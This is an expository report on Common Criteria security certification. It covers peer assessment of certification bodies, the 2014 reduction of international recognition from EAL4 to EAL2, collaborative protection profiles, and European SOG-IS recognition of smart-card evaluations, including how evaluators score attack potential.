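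The regulation's chapter on peer assessment attaches no penalty to a negative opinion beyond this publicity. The national authority must withdraw a body's authorization if the body no longer meets the conditions, but the same authority decides whether it does, and may be reluctant to close down part of its own country's scheme. However, the EU requires any outside state that wants recognition for certificates at the "high" level to accept an equivalent peer assessment mechanism as part of its agreement with the EU.

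EU states also check the national authorities that supervise the certification bodies. Under the rota in ENISA's *The concept of Peer Reviews*, the 30 authorities of the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway must each undergo a review between 2026 and 2030. Each authority must also help to review at least two others. Under the EU rules published on EUR-Lex, the reviewers use a self-assessment questionnaire, documents and a visit with interviews, and the certification group endorses a public summary.

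Reviewers check, among other things, whether an authority keeps its certification work separate from its supervision. In Sweden, the Defence Materiel Administration is the national authority and also runs the certification body, so reviewers have to find out whether one part of the agency can hold another part to the rules.

### Known results

The worldwide arrangement publishes little beyond changes in its membership. When Singapore, Poland and Qatar became issuing members, Common Criteria published notices of one or two sentences that welcomed the country or gave the new number of schemes. The notice about Qatar does not show whether its certification body passed at once or needed six months of corrections. A stalled application would probably not have produced a notice, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from this source.

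The notices about the UK and New Zealand, which stopped issuing certificates, are longer, but neither mentions a peer assessment. The one about New Zealand appeared in November 2022, thirteen months after the change took effect. Nothing suggests that either country left to avoid a bad result. But an issuing member can withdraw its certification body at any time, so a body that expected to fail an assessment could leave first, and outsiders would see only a voluntary departure.

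European states have begun to publish more, so far mostly about the national authorities. In May 2025, Belgium, Cyprus, Estonia and the European Commission carried out a pilot peer review of Germany's authority, for which Germany had volunteered. ENISA reported "interesting findings and follow-up actions". The compulsory reviews started in 2026. ENISA's *Planning of Peer Reviews for 2026* shows that Slovakia, Germany and Malta had completed theirs by the end of June, and links to summary reports for the first two. France's review is not due until 2030.

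Sweden's review is planned for 8 and 9 December 2026, with the Netherlands and, subject to confirmation, Cyprus as reviewers. Cypriot officials may therefore be able to question the Swedish authority directly, although their country probably could not supply an expert for a shadow certification. They would learn less about evaluations than such an expert, because a review in the 2026 program takes two days on site, compared with up to two weeks for a shadow certification, and covers how the authority supervises rather than how well a particular product was evaluated.

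Certification bodies have had little time to undergo peer assessment under the EUCC. The regulation has applied since 27 February 2025, so with a five-year interval, a body that started certifying at the "high" level that day might not have its first assessment until early 2030. Assessors may also reuse results up to five years old from assessments under other schemes. This saves work, but some of the first EUCC reports may therefore rest partly on visits made under the older, more confidential rules.

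### How much the visitors can find out

A body that issues 30 certificates a year would issue 150 between assessments, and the visiting experts might study only two. Applicants under the worldwide arrangement and assessed bodies under the EUCC also draw up the list from which the experts choose, so they can put their best certifiers on the cases they expect to nominate. The experts then learn what a body can do when it knows that foreigners will read the file, which may differ from its usual work.

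Members also have reasons not to fail one another. Only the 18 states that issue certificates have many experienced certifiers, so people who assess another state's body may have their own assessed by some of the same colleagues a few years later. A negative verdict would also cast doubt on certificates that the assessors' own governments have recognized and on products that their ministries already use. But competition gives members a reason to be strict, since lenient foreign laboratories can undercut their own. It is hard to tell which motive is stronger, and outsiders cannot check because the verdicts are not published.

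Despite these problems, a shadow certification can uncover things that an audit of documents would miss. The preamble of the SOG-IS agreement acknowledges that even the most carefully written criteria "cannot cover every eventuality", and that evaluators and those who oversee them often have to use expert judgment. An experienced certifier can judge whether another certifier's comments on laboratory reports are any good, whereas an auditor with a checklist can establish only that every report has them. For example, the experienced certifier might notice that the laboratory never tried to reach the firewall's management interface from outside, and that its certifier did not ask why.

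The visitors probably also learn from the visit. Two certification bodies can disagree about how long a laboratory should keep looking for vulnerabilities. After two weeks of arguing about borderline decisions in a real case, they are more likely to decide the next one alike. A state that relies on foreign certificates needs this kind of agreement, which is difficult to write into a standard.

A successful shadow certification is therefore fairly good evidence that a body knew how to supervise an evaluation at the time of the visit. It is weaker evidence about the body's routine work four years later, when some of the certifiers may have left, and weaker still about the laboratories, unless assessors have tested them directly, as SOG-IS allows. The members of the worldwide arrangement already had both procedures in place in 2014, when they reduced general recognition partly because they distrusted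 each other's work.

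## Why recognition was cut from EAL4 to EAL2 in 2014

For fourteen years the members of the arrangement recognized one another's evaluations up to EAL4, which includes a study of the source code. Since September 2014 they have generally recognized them only up to EAL2, which does not include one. Members can still issue EAL4 certificates, and companies still pay for them, but the other members have agreed to accept less of the work behind them.

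The official texts present the new rules mainly as a way to make results comparable across countries. People who worked in evaluation at the time also suspected that some states no longer trusted each other's certificates. American officials, who had changed their own rules first, wanted faster, cheaper evaluations.

### The American scheme changes its rules

Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reported that vendors in the United States found Common Criteria evaluations too expensive and cumbersome, and that security experts called them a paperwork drill. Wesley Higaki, who directed product certification at the software company Symantec, said, "We're just going through the motions." Vendors had little choice but to have their products evaluated, because the government required evaluated products on networks that carried sensitive information.

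Evaluations also took too long for the market. Critics in Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010) pointed out that the evaluation cycle did not fit an 18-month product life cycle. An agency that required a certificate might therefore have to buy a version the maker was about to replace.

In early 2010 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the NSA office that runs the American scheme, announced that it would evaluate only products that claimed conformity with a protection profile developed in the United States. If no such profile existed, it might consider a product, but only at EAL2. A Swedish company, for example, could no longer get an American EAL4 evaluation of its firewall based on a security target it had written itself.

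Route Fifty called the new policy a step back from mutual recognition. The policy formally applied only to evaluations by the American scheme, and the United States was still supposed to recognize EAL4 certificates from abroad. But American agencies were now more likely to ask for products that met American profiles, and a Swedish certificate based on the company's own security target would not show that a product met them.

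Manufacturers feared that other countries would do the same. In June 2011, Intel (2011) invited comments on a discussion draft, *Common Criteria Embrace, Reform, Extend* (2011), which repeated the complaints about cost and delay and added that results were often inconsistent between laboratories. The draft put some of the blame on manufacturers for using their security targets to draw "very specific boundaries" around what evaluators would examine, which it said had confused customers and weakened recognition.

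The draft proposed that manufacturers, laboratories and national schemes form technical communities to write shared profiles. It suggested communities for twelve areas, including routers, operating systems and web applications. If every member accepted the same profile for routers, no country would need its own profile or evaluation. The manufacturers therefore supported shared profiles to preserve recognition. At a conference in 2010, Steven Lipner, by then at Microsoft, had called mutual recognition the "jewel in the crown" for vendors.

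### From the Paris statement to the new text

The CCRA Management Committee met in Paris on 17 September 2012 and agreed on a statement about the future of the arrangement. According to the *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all nations supported the idea of collaborative protection profiles. The committee also proposed limiting recognition to EAL2 for every product evaluated without such a profile. Two nations, which the committee did not name, disagreed with this limit, and the committee planned more workshops to reach a consensus.

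Its officers were to present a detailed proposal for a new arrangement in early 2013, but the members did not ratify one until 8 September 2014. Any change required unanimity, so the two nations must eventually have agreed, but it is unclear what persuaded them. The Paris statement already included the exception that allows some profiles to go up to EAL4, so it was not a concession to them.

Under the 2014 text, which Common Criteria summarizes next to its catalogue, members recognize product certificates of two kinds:

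- Certificates for evaluations at EAL1 or EAL2. These may also cover flaw remediation, which means the maker's procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting them.
- Certificates for evaluations against a collaborative protection profile. These may include checks from levels up to EAL4, and flaw remediation. The profile must come from an international technical community that the Management Committee has endorsed.

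EAL4 is therefore still within the arrangement's scope, but Annex K allows a collaborative profile to go above EAL2 only if its community can show that the results "can be reproduced between schemes". A firewall maker cannot meet this condition alone, however good its laboratory is, because the community has to show that laboratories in, for example, Japan and Sweden would reach the same results from the same checks.

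During a 36-month transition ending in September 2017, the members still applied the old EAL4 limit to evaluations already under way and to updates of older certificates. Certificates issued before 8 September 2014 kept their existing recognition, as BSI confirms.

To write a collaborative profile, a technical community sets the security requirements for one type of product and writes a supporting document on how to check them. Individual states can publish statements endorsing the result. A certification body then certifies the profile, sometimes together with the first product that uses it. The supporting document is the main difference from an ordinary evaluation. Evaluators using the general methodology decide for themselves how to test whether a firewall blocks forbidden traffic. A supporting document might specify which packets to send and what the firewall should do with each one,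 so two laboratories have less room to differ.

For the same reason, a company may not add anything to the profile. In *The Price to Pay* (2012), Rasma Mozuraite Araby, a lead evaluator at the evaluation company atsec, quoted the clauses of the Paris statement under which a certificate that claimed a collaborative profile could not include security functions or assurance requirements beyond those in the profile. If the Swedish firewall could also scan e-mail attachments and the firewall profile did not mention scanning, the company would have to either leave the scanner out of the evaluation or write its own security target that included it and receive recognition only up to EAL2.

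### One firewall before and after

The German agency BSI has certified genugate, a firewall made by the German company genua, under both sets of rules. It certified version 6.3 on 29 September 2010 (BSI 2010) and version 11.0 on 23 February 2026 (BSI 2026). Both evaluations were at EAL4 with additions, and neither used a protection profile. The certificates differ in what BSI printed next to the mark of the worldwide arrangement.

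| | GeNUGate 6.3 (2010) | genugate 11.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the evaluation | EAL4 with additions | EAL4 with additions |
| Attacker strength in the tests | High | High |
| Wording beside the worldwide mark | "for components up to EAL 4" | "recognition for components up to EAL 2 and ALC_FLR only" |
| Attacker strength that other members recognize | Enhanced-basic | Basic |
| Procedures for correcting flaws | Outside recognition | Within recognition |
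| Recognition under the European SOG-IS agreement | Up to EAL4 | Up to EAL4 |

"ALC_FLR" is the standard's code for flaw remediation. A Japanese ministry considering the firewall in 2010 could rely on its government to recognize everything that EAL4 involves. By 2026, that recognition no longer covered the German evaluators' study of the source code. A Dutch ministry lost no recognition, because the Netherlands also belongs to the SOG-IS agreement, which still recognizes ordinary products up to EAL4.

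Recognition had never covered the whole evaluation. In 2010 the evaluators tested genugate against attackers with high attack potential, but the other members recognized only the weaker test that belongs to EAL4. The new rules also cover genua's procedures for dealing with flaws, which the old ones excluded. This addition has some value because buyers of a firewall depend on these procedures for years after the evaluation. But it hardly makes up for losing the source code review and the checks on the maker's development site, which start at EAL3.

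### Did the members distrust each other?

In 2000 six certification bodies, one of them shared by Australia and New Zealand, issued certificates under the arrangement. By 2014 there were about sixteen. Members had to trust the new bodies, many of which had not helped write the criteria. The number of pairs of bodies that needed to understand each other's standards rose from 15 to about 120.

The founders had relied on this kind of understanding. In the 2000 text, published by Common Criteria, they planned to develop "trust in each other's technical judgement and competence". Such trust was probably easier to develop when most of the people involved had worked together on the criteria.

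Several participants thought that the growth in membership had caused problems. Tony Boswell, technical manager of the British laboratory SiVenture, wrote in *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (2012) that consistency between schemes and laboratories was especially important "as more countries issue certificates". He called the new limit a "retreat to EAL2" for most types of product. Gerald Krummeck, head of atsec's German laboratory, wrote in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* that some nations had apparently concluded they could not trust other nations' certificates up to the levels they had accepted before.

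Krummeck inferred the distrust from the Paris statement and did not name a state or a bad certificate. His colleague Helmut Kurth was more specific about the cause. He wrote in atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013) that the arrangement did not specify the technical competence required of schemes and laboratories, and that it lacked oversight procedures that would ensure comparable results. He had made the same criticism at a conference in April 2012, before the Paris meeting.

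The Management Committee's announcement does not mention distrust, but this is weak evidence that distrust played no part, since governments seldom admit in public documents that they doubt a partner's work. Lowering the limit for everyone avoided the drawbacks of two alternatives. Rejecting certificates from particular bodies would have meant accusing a partner, and compulsory peer checks would have meant letting foreign experts into agencies that may have secrets to protect.

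The best evidence for distrust may be that the European states continued to recognize one another's EAL4 evaluations of ordinary products such as genugate, even without a collaborative profile. If the only problem had been that EAL4 evaluations are difficult to repeat, these states should also have objected to their neighbors' certificates. But their group was much smaller. In 2010 Germany recognized ordinary certificates under the current SOG-IS agreement only from France, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK. These states seem to have accepted judgments they could not repeat because they knew who had made them. They may also simply have seen no reason to reopen an agreement that had taken effect in April 2010.

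### Results that depend on the evaluator

The official texts give far more support to the explanation that results depended too much on who did the evaluation. In its 2012 announcement, the CCRA Management Committee expected collaborative profiles to help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". The condition in Annex K is even better evidence. In exchange for recognition above EAL2, the members asked for checks that different schemes could reproduce, rather than a more experienced laboratory or a stricter certification body.

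The concern predated 2012. Kurth recalled that in 2008 the board developing the criteria had set objectives for a new version, and that the main difficulties were subjectivity and the skills evaluators needed. In his view, the members had done nothing since then to improve the criteria or the methodology. He compared writing collaborative profiles on this basis to constructing high-rises from "rotten building blocks".

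Boswell noted that EAL4 "may not mean quite the same thing" for a smart card and a large software product, because a smart card is small and does few things, so evaluators can study it closely. A large software product may contain vastly more code, and evaluators read a subset of it. The new approach was modelled on the expert groups for smart cards, which had already agreed on attack methods and on what laboratories needed to be able to do.

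While Kurth was helping to write a protection profile for operating systems, the group discussed whether evaluators of an open-source product should be allowed to look at its source code. One national scheme initially objected that this would "destroy comparability". If that view had prevailed, evaluators would have had to ignore code that any attacker could download and study. Kurth did not name the scheme and was arguing against its position, so its officials might have described the discussion differently. But his account shows a real conflict, because evaluators find more if they can use everything available, while their results are easier to compare if they all use the same limited material.

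This explanation does not fully account for the choice of EAL2. The search for vulnerabilities depends on the laboratory's skill even at EAL2, so lowering the limit reduces the role of judgment but does not eliminate it. The members may have chosen EAL2 partly because the American scheme had capped products without a protection profile at that level since 2010.

### Would the cut save time and money?

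American officials openly wanted faster and cheaper evaluations. In a brochure for industry and government buyers, NIAP (2023) promised vendors that profile-based testing would mean "more predictability, greater speed, less cost" and a wider market. NIAP published the brochure thirteen years after the 2010 policy change, so it may describe the reasons more neatly than officials would have at the time, but it fits the complaints made before the change.

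The arrangement had always had similar aims. In 2000 its members already planned to make evaluations more cost-effective and to discard requirements that did not contribute significantly to assurance. These passages support profiles and leaner checks in general, but they give no reason for members to stop recognizing EAL4 evaluations that a company has already paid for, since an EAL4 evaluation costs the same whether or not other countries recognize it.

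The limit could increase costs for some buyers. Mozuraite Araby of atsec pointed out that recognition lets many customers share the cost of one evaluation. Governments that wanted more than EAL2, or functions that a profile did not include, would have to go outside the arrangement. The same product might then need several evaluations, even if the governments had identical requirements. Waterfall's Dutch and Singaporean certificates may be an example.

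The limit can also save money indirectly, by giving manufacturers less reason to buy deep evaluations. Suppose the Swedish company sells most of its firewalls in countries that belong only to the worldwide arrangement. An EAL4 certificate gets no more recognition there than an EAL2 certificate, so unless a customer insists on more, the company will probably choose EAL2, which is cheaper because the evaluators do less work.

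The wish for cheaper evaluations explains why the United States preferred profiles, and why it probably had little interest in defending EAL4. The wish for comparable results has the best support in the official texts, and helps explain why the members kept an exception for checks that schemes can reproduce. The evidence for distrust comes from participants' accounts and the contrast with Europe, but without distrust there is no good explanation of why governments accepted evaluators' judgment from a few neighbors and not from the wider membership. The three motives also reinforced each other. A state has more need to repeat a foreign laboratory's results when it distrusts the laboratory, so it will want tests so precise that trust hardly matters.

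### Can a checklist replace an expert?

Krummeck objected to the idea that more precise instructions would make evaluations trustworthy. He wrote that he had learned in thirty years of IT security work that an evaluation reduced to a checklist has "no value at all". He suspected that some members of the Management Committee wanted to program "evaluation robots" with detailed profiles because they did not want to raise the standard of their laboratories.

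His main argument was that products are too complex and too different from one another to evaluate by checklist. Two firewalls may have little in common internally. A checklist written before the evaluator sees the product can cover only what firewalls generally share, but a serious flaw may lie in a part unique to one of them. An evaluator restricted to the checklist would have to ignore that flaw.

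Krummeck compared evaluators to doctors and judges. He did not mind a doctor using a checklist to avoid missing an important step, but he would leave a doctor who could diagnose only the diseases on the list. He also accepted that two judges may decide the same case differently, as long as each gives reasons that a higher court can examine. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should document what it did and why, so that a certification body can follow the argument. Laboratories that do poor work should lose their licenses.

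One reader replied that repeatability does not require identical instructions for everyone. If a laboratory documents its test plans and procedures well enough, another laboratory can run the same tests on the same product and should get the same results. Krummeck agreed, and was worried about a much narrower definition of repeatability that others were using as a reason to lower assurance. Such documentation would let one state verify another's work afterward. But to rely on a certificate without repeating the work, a state needs both laboratories to have thought of the same tests, which documentation does not ensure.

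Another reader, who commented anonymously, thought Krummeck had ignored the reason for the change. The old process took so much time, effort and money that it produced certificates for products no longer on sale. NIAP wanted government buyers to have evaluated products they could still buy. The reader added that the new approach did not compromise vulnerability analysis, the one area where some subjectivity was acceptable.

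EAL2 still includes vulnerability analysis, but other members now recognize that analysis only against a weaker attacker. Without the source code, even an expert will miss some flaws.

Krummeck's argument is stronger for unusual products than for common features. A fixed set of tests can establish quite reliably whether a firewall blocks the traffic it should, and every laboratory should get the same result, but the tests cannot show whether the maker has introduced a new kind of mistake. The critics at atsec also had a commercial interest, since their company sells the expert work that profiles were supposed to reduce. That is a reason to discount their predictions somewhat and look at what happened next, though it does not refute what they said about complexity.

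### Collaborative profiles since 2014

In August 2013, almost a year after the Paris meeting, atsec's Kurth counted 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website. None was collaborative, and he knew of no technical community close to publishing one. The oldest entries that Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* still listed in November 2025 cover firewalls and drive encryption and date from 27 February 2015. The members thus seem to have lowered the general limit several months before companies had a collaborative profile to use instead, though the transition period softened the effect.

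The November 2025 list has 21 entries, but some are older versions of other entries, and some are modules that add requirements to another profile. Without the repeated versions, about 13 profiles and modules remain, covering network devices, firewalls, drive encryption, databases, printers, biometric unlocking, USB storage, security chips and application software.

Reviewers have finished checking whether the supporting documents comply with the criteria and the methodology for 12 of the 21 entries. The other nine are still waiting for this check, one since March 2018, and none has a certification report. Mutual recognition does not cover a profile without such a report, although a certification body can certify the profile along with the first product that uses it.

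Operating systems were among the twelve areas in the manufacturers' 2011 draft, but the list has no collaborative profile for them. Kurth's experience suggests that disagreement over evaluation was the reason. After 18 months of work on an operating system profile, his group had agreed fairly easily on the basic functions, but agreement on how evaluators should check them was "hard to impossible" because the two example systems had different customers, designs and development methods. The profiles that communities did finish are mostly for products with a narrower purpose.

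Finished profiles also need maintenance. In late 2025, the drive encryption community asked for public comments by 8 December on changes to several test instructions, according to Common Criteria. Evaluators who decide for themselves how to test a product can adapt at once to a new attack or an unclear requirement, but when the instructions are part of an agreed document, a community has to revise it first.

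The number of certificates that use collaborative profiles is harder to find. *CC Statistics for 2018*, by the Spanish security company jtsec, counts evaluations based on protection profiles of every kind, including national ones, so collaborative profiles can account for only part of its total. That total was 88 of the 295 products certified in 2018, or 30%, up from 79 the year before. The number of products certified at EAL2 fell from 91 to 55 between 2017 and 2018.

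The drop at EAL2 is surprising because 2018 was the first full year after the transition. EAL2 was now the highest level with general recognition, which might have led companies to move down from EAL4. Profile-based evaluations grew by only nine, so a simple switch to profiles cannot explain most of the drop. Comparing two years is not enough to show whether the new limit contributed to it.

No collaborative profile on the list goes above EAL2. The highest is for databases, at EAL2 plus flaw remediation, and those for biometric modules are at EAL1. Most of the others list their EAL as "none" because they specify their own checks instead of using a standard package, so "none" does not mean that the product went untested.

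Using one of the firewall profiles would not have let genua keep worldwide recognition at EAL4 either, because those profiles also claim no assurance level. They might not suit its product, genugate, because they cover traffic filtering, while genugate also relies on proxies, programs that stand between two networks and control the data passing through. Companies are not allowed to add functions to a collaborative profile.

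The communities probably have several reasons for not using the exception for higher levels. To use it, they would have to show that schemes in different countries can reproduce a source code review, which members already doubted they could compare. Manufacturers also help write the profiles and have little reason to request more expensive checks on their own products. European governments that want deeper evaluations can use their own agreement, so they do not need to persuade the other members.

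## How European states kept recognizing high-assurance evaluations

The European agreement is named after SOG-IS, a Senior Officials Group that advised the Commission. According to CORDIS's *Information systems security*, the member states of the European Communities set up the group in March 1992, when they also adopted a two-year action plan on information security. Each state remained responsible for its own security and public order, so the preamble to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 31 March 1992* (1992) concluded that any common approach needed "close collaboration with senior officials of the Member States". In November 1997 SOG-IS approved a text on recognizing ITSEC certificates, which took effect in March 1998, seven months before the signing in Arlington.

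The states have replaced that text twice. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* gives the terms of both successors:

| | Version 2 (1999) | Version 3 (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories at the start | 10 | 8 |
| Limit for ordinary products | EAL7 | EAL4 |
| Limit for smart cards and similar devices | EAL7 | EAL7 |
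| Whose certificates counted above EAL4 | France, Germany, the UK; the Netherlands from 2009 | France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK |

Since April 2010, SOG-IS has recognized most certificates only up to EAL4. It recognizes certificates up to EAL7 only in technical domains such as smart cards, and only from certification bodies that have qualified in the domain. The common claim that SOG-IS recognizes certificates up to EAL7 without these restrictions was true of the 1999 version but is now wrong.

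The Europeans therefore narrowed general recognition four years before the worldwide arrangement did, although they stopped at EAL4 rather than EAL2. The contrast between a trusting Europe and a suspicious wider membership is less sharp than the 2014 change alone suggests, because even a small group of neighbors accepted one another's highest-level evaluations only for some products. BSI does not give a reason, but the 2010 text requires "additional proof of competencies" before members recognize anything higher, so the members probably doubted that every body able to supervise an EAL4 evaluation could also supervise an EAL6 one.

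### Who could join and who could issue

Only government organizations from the European Union or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland, may join SOG-IS. As in the worldwide arrangement, members may issue certificates or only accept them, and the agreement is not binding. Its rules for certification bodies are stricter, however. SOG-IS allows one body per country and excludes purely commercial ones, because the agreement "requires mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations". It also requires technical monitoring of evaluations, which the government's own technical staff must do.

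*International Agreements*, by France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists ten signatories: the eight from 2010 plus Austria and Italy. Cyprus could have applied as an EU member but is not among them, so the worldwide limit of EAL2 still applies there.

Some states took years to become issuers. Italy's ordinary certificates gained recognition in December 2010, and Sweden's and Norway's in May 2013. Recognition covered Norway's certificates only if Norwegian laboratories had done the evaluation. Spain could issue at EAL4 from the start and had already applied for the smart card domain, but BSI did not recognize Spain's high-level smart card certificates until May 2013.

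If the Swedish company also made a chip for passports, it would do better to have the chip evaluated in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Spain. Sweden has not qualified for smart cards, so other members would recognize a Swedish EAL6 certificate for the chip only up to EAL4.

### The two domains

The first domain covers smart cards and similar devices, where much of the security depends on the chip itself. SOG-IS's examples include the chips in bank-style cards, the finished cards, and the security chips in personal computers. An attacker can usually get hold of such a device and take it to a workshop. A passport chip, for example, is carried around by its owner and has to protect its keys without the locked room that can protect a firewall.

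The second domain, hardware devices with security boxes, came later. In September 2014, when BSI listed the certificates it recognized, it still described this domain as being set up. The domain covers products that are built from separate parts on circuit boards and rely on a casing to keep attackers out. SOG-IS's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements For Security Evaluations Of Hardware Devices With Security Boxes* lists payment terminals and the units that record driving times in trucks as examples. An EAL7 data diode would not normally belong to either domain, so most of the work behind its certificate is not recognized abroad.

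Smart cards also have an unusual supply chain, in which one company may make the chip, another the operating system and a third the application. The laboratory that evaluates the software needs to know how far it can rely on the chip, which a laboratory in another country may have evaluated. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) puts attack testing at about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for software on an already certified chip. Without recognition, each software maker might have to pay for the chip tests again. Smart card laboratories and manufacturers rely on foreign certificates in their daily work, whereas a ministry may do so once every few years when it buys a firewall.

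### Few certifiers and demanding laboratories

Four certification bodies had qualified for smart cards when version 3 took effect, and Spain's later became the fifth. Five bodies form only ten pairs, compared with about 120 in the worldwide arrangement, so the officials could realistically know each other's work.

They also agreed on what a laboratory must be able to do. Each certification body regularly audits its laboratories' skills and equipment, and bodies avoid licensing a laboratory that already holds a license from another member, unless the states concerned agree. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023), which is based on the SOG-IS document, preserves the list of requirements for the second domain. Evaluators must be able to read both the device's source code and the machine-level code compiled from it, because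 some defects are visible only in the machine-level code. The laboratory must own a basic set of tools, from screwdrivers and dental mirrors to a digital oscilloscope, and have unlimited access to more specialized equipment. If a job requires rare chip equipment, the laboratory may pass that part to one competent for smart cards, with the certification body's consent.

These requirements address part of Kurth's complaint that the worldwide arrangement did not specify what competence laboratories needed. They are easier to write for a narrow class of product, since nobody could draw up a comparable equipment list for "IT products" in general.

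### A shared list of attacks

A laboratory can own every tool on the list without knowing what its rivals have learned to do with them. Members of the smart card industry therefore began meeting in an informal group called the International Security Certification Initiative. Alain Merle, the technical manager of a French laboratory, spoke on its behalf. In *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, he listed the participants as chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. He said the speed of change was one reason for having separate rules for smart cards, and added that powerful attacks were not necessarily expensive.

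The group's work passed to a SOG-IS subgroup on hardware attacks, JHAS, which reports to the certification bodies' Joint Interpretation Working Group. JHAS experts keep a catalogue of attack methods. Evaluators have to consider every method but need not carry out all of them, and they agree with the certification body on which to use for a particular product. They should also look for new attacks.

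The published catalogue contains only general outlines, and ENISA refers readers who want details to the certification bodies. Some examples use theoretical chip designs, partly to protect the chipmakers' secrets, according to slides on the Common Criteria website. The details are secret because a complete catalogue would be a manual for criminals, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the catalogue is up to date.

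In 2012, Boswell was still asking how participants who compete with each other could work together without "stealing" ideas or staff, or putting reputations at risk. His list of challenges began with "repeatability", which he wrote three times. The number of attacks kept growing, but the time for an evaluation did not increase.

### How evaluators score an attack

The catalogue lists attacks for evaluators to try. Evaluators also need a common way to decide whether a successful attack is serious enough to fail the product. Someone with unlimited time and money could extract the secrets from almost any chip, so the decision depends on how much attack potential the attack requires.

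ENISA's scoring document, which the EU took over from SOG-IS, divides an attack into two phases. In the identification phase, someone works out the attack and shows that it succeeds. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker repeats it on another copy of the device, following the first attacker's script. Evaluators score both phases for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment. For identification only, they also score whether the attacker needed special test samples, such as ones whose secrets are already known.

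Suppose a laboratory finds a successful attack on the Swedish company's passport chip. The findings below are invented, but the points are ENISA's:

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month | 3 | Under a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Sensitive | 4 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Between 30 and 100 | 2 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
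| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Special test samples | None needed | 0 | Does not apply | |
| Sum | | 17 | | 10 |

The total is 27. The thresholds are as follows:

- 0 to 15: no rating
- 16 to 20: resistant to attackers with basic attack potential
- 21 to 24: enhanced-basic
- 25 to 30: moderate
- 31 and above: high

If this is the easiest attack that works, the chip resists attackers of moderate potential but fails an evaluation that requires resistance to attackers of high potential. A high total means that the attack is hard, which favors the manufacturer.

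The result can depend on a single classification. Equipment that costs between €10,000 and €200,000 normally counts as specialized, and more expensive equipment as "bespoke", which earns 5 points for identification and 6 for exploitation. If the attack had required a €210,000 instrument, the total would have been 31 and the chip would have passed. Price is the main guide, but evaluators may reconsider the category if an attacker could rent the instrument. Two honest laboratories could easily disagree about the category. The laboratory has to justify its scores, and the manufacturer may challenge them. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides.

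Several rules limit such disagreements. Evaluators count the time an attacker would need rather than the time they spent themselves, so a laboratory can extrapolate from a shorter test if it has measurements to support this. They must also rate the attack as an outsider would experience it, without credit for methods that only their laboratory has. An attack that needs too many samples counts as impractical, which automatically gives the device a high rating. For identification, the limit is 2,000 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower, where *n* is the number of devices the company expects to make. For a production run of 20,000, the limit is 1,025.

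The experts revise the table as equipment gets cheaper and attackers get better. Merle's presentation, which introduced the factor for special test samples, gave the most closely guarded kind 6 points, and it now earns 9. The threshold for a high rating was already 31 in that presentation. The second domain has a separate scoring document, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

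Manufacturers benefit from generous points and are well placed to argue for them. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, JHAS is "industry-led", Eurosmart operates it, and its director works for the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Certification bodies and device users also take part, and the certification body makes the final decision on a score. The people who know most about attacks on chips often work for companies that sell chips or are paid to evaluate them, and a group without these people would probably have produced a worse catalogue.

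### Why did it work for smart cards?

By late 2012, smart cards had received more than 500 Common Criteria certificates, by far the most of any product category, according to Boswell. The announcement of CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks* called smart cards one of the most successful uses of the standard. Success here means only that companies and governments used the certificates and accepted them from abroad. Some certified chips later turned out to have serious flaws.

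Political closeness is at most a partial explanation. The members were European neighbors, most of them in the EU, and their governments already shared secrets in other settings, which probably made it easier to let foreign officials into laboratories and to circulate details of attacks. But closeness cannot explain why the same governments accepted one another's EAL7 certificates for chips but not for firewalls, or why Sweden and Italy did not qualify for smart cards.

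Expertise also spread to countries that could not take part in European recognition. Japan could not join SOG-IS however good its laboratories became, but its Information-technology Promotion Agency, which runs the Japanese certification body, had staff trained in chip testing at European laboratories, according to IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification[Hardware]*. The agency has also helped develop sample cards for testing how well laboratories can carry out attacks. GlobalPlatform, an industry organization for secure chips and software, has an attack expert group open to members from any country. O'Donoghue's *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026) lists the conditions as suitable expertise, a non-disclosure agreement, an encryption key and no more than two people per member. Experts can therefore share sensitive knowledge even if their governments are not on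 friendly terms. Political closeness may matter more for recognition, which requires persuading a ministry to rely on a foreign state's certificate, something GlobalPlatform's members do not have to do.

Another explanation is that chips are simple, but this does not account for the improvement in smart card evaluation over time. Boswell's remark that EAL4 means something different for a smart card and for a large software product supports the explanation, as does the short time a laboratory needs to test a new chip, about three person-months. Yet the early certificates were not very consistent. Reid and Looi, of the Queensland University of Technology, examined smart card certificates issued under ITSEC and the Common Criteria and argued that they "may not be all they seem". Boswell also said that smart card evaluation took a while to really work internationally. Chips did not become simpler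 in that time, so the improvement must have come from something else, most likely the expert groups' work on methods.

Simplicity also poorly explains which other products in the catalogue have a technical domain. A payment terminal has one even though it may run a full operating system with several network connections, while a data diode, which does only one thing, has none. Unlike the diode, the terminal has a large number of buyers in many countries who need the same assurance.

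Shared demand appears to have helped European states keep recognizing high-assurance evaluations. Boswell mentioned payment schemes among the groups the experts worked with. National and European rules for passports, residence permits and identity cards require at least EAL4 with the strongest vulnerability test, according to Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents*. Spanish border guards have to rely on the chips in German passports, and German guards on the chips in Spanish ones, so each country has an interest in how well the other's chips were tested. Demand on this scale gave manufacturers and laboratories a reason to spend years on catalogues and scoring tables.

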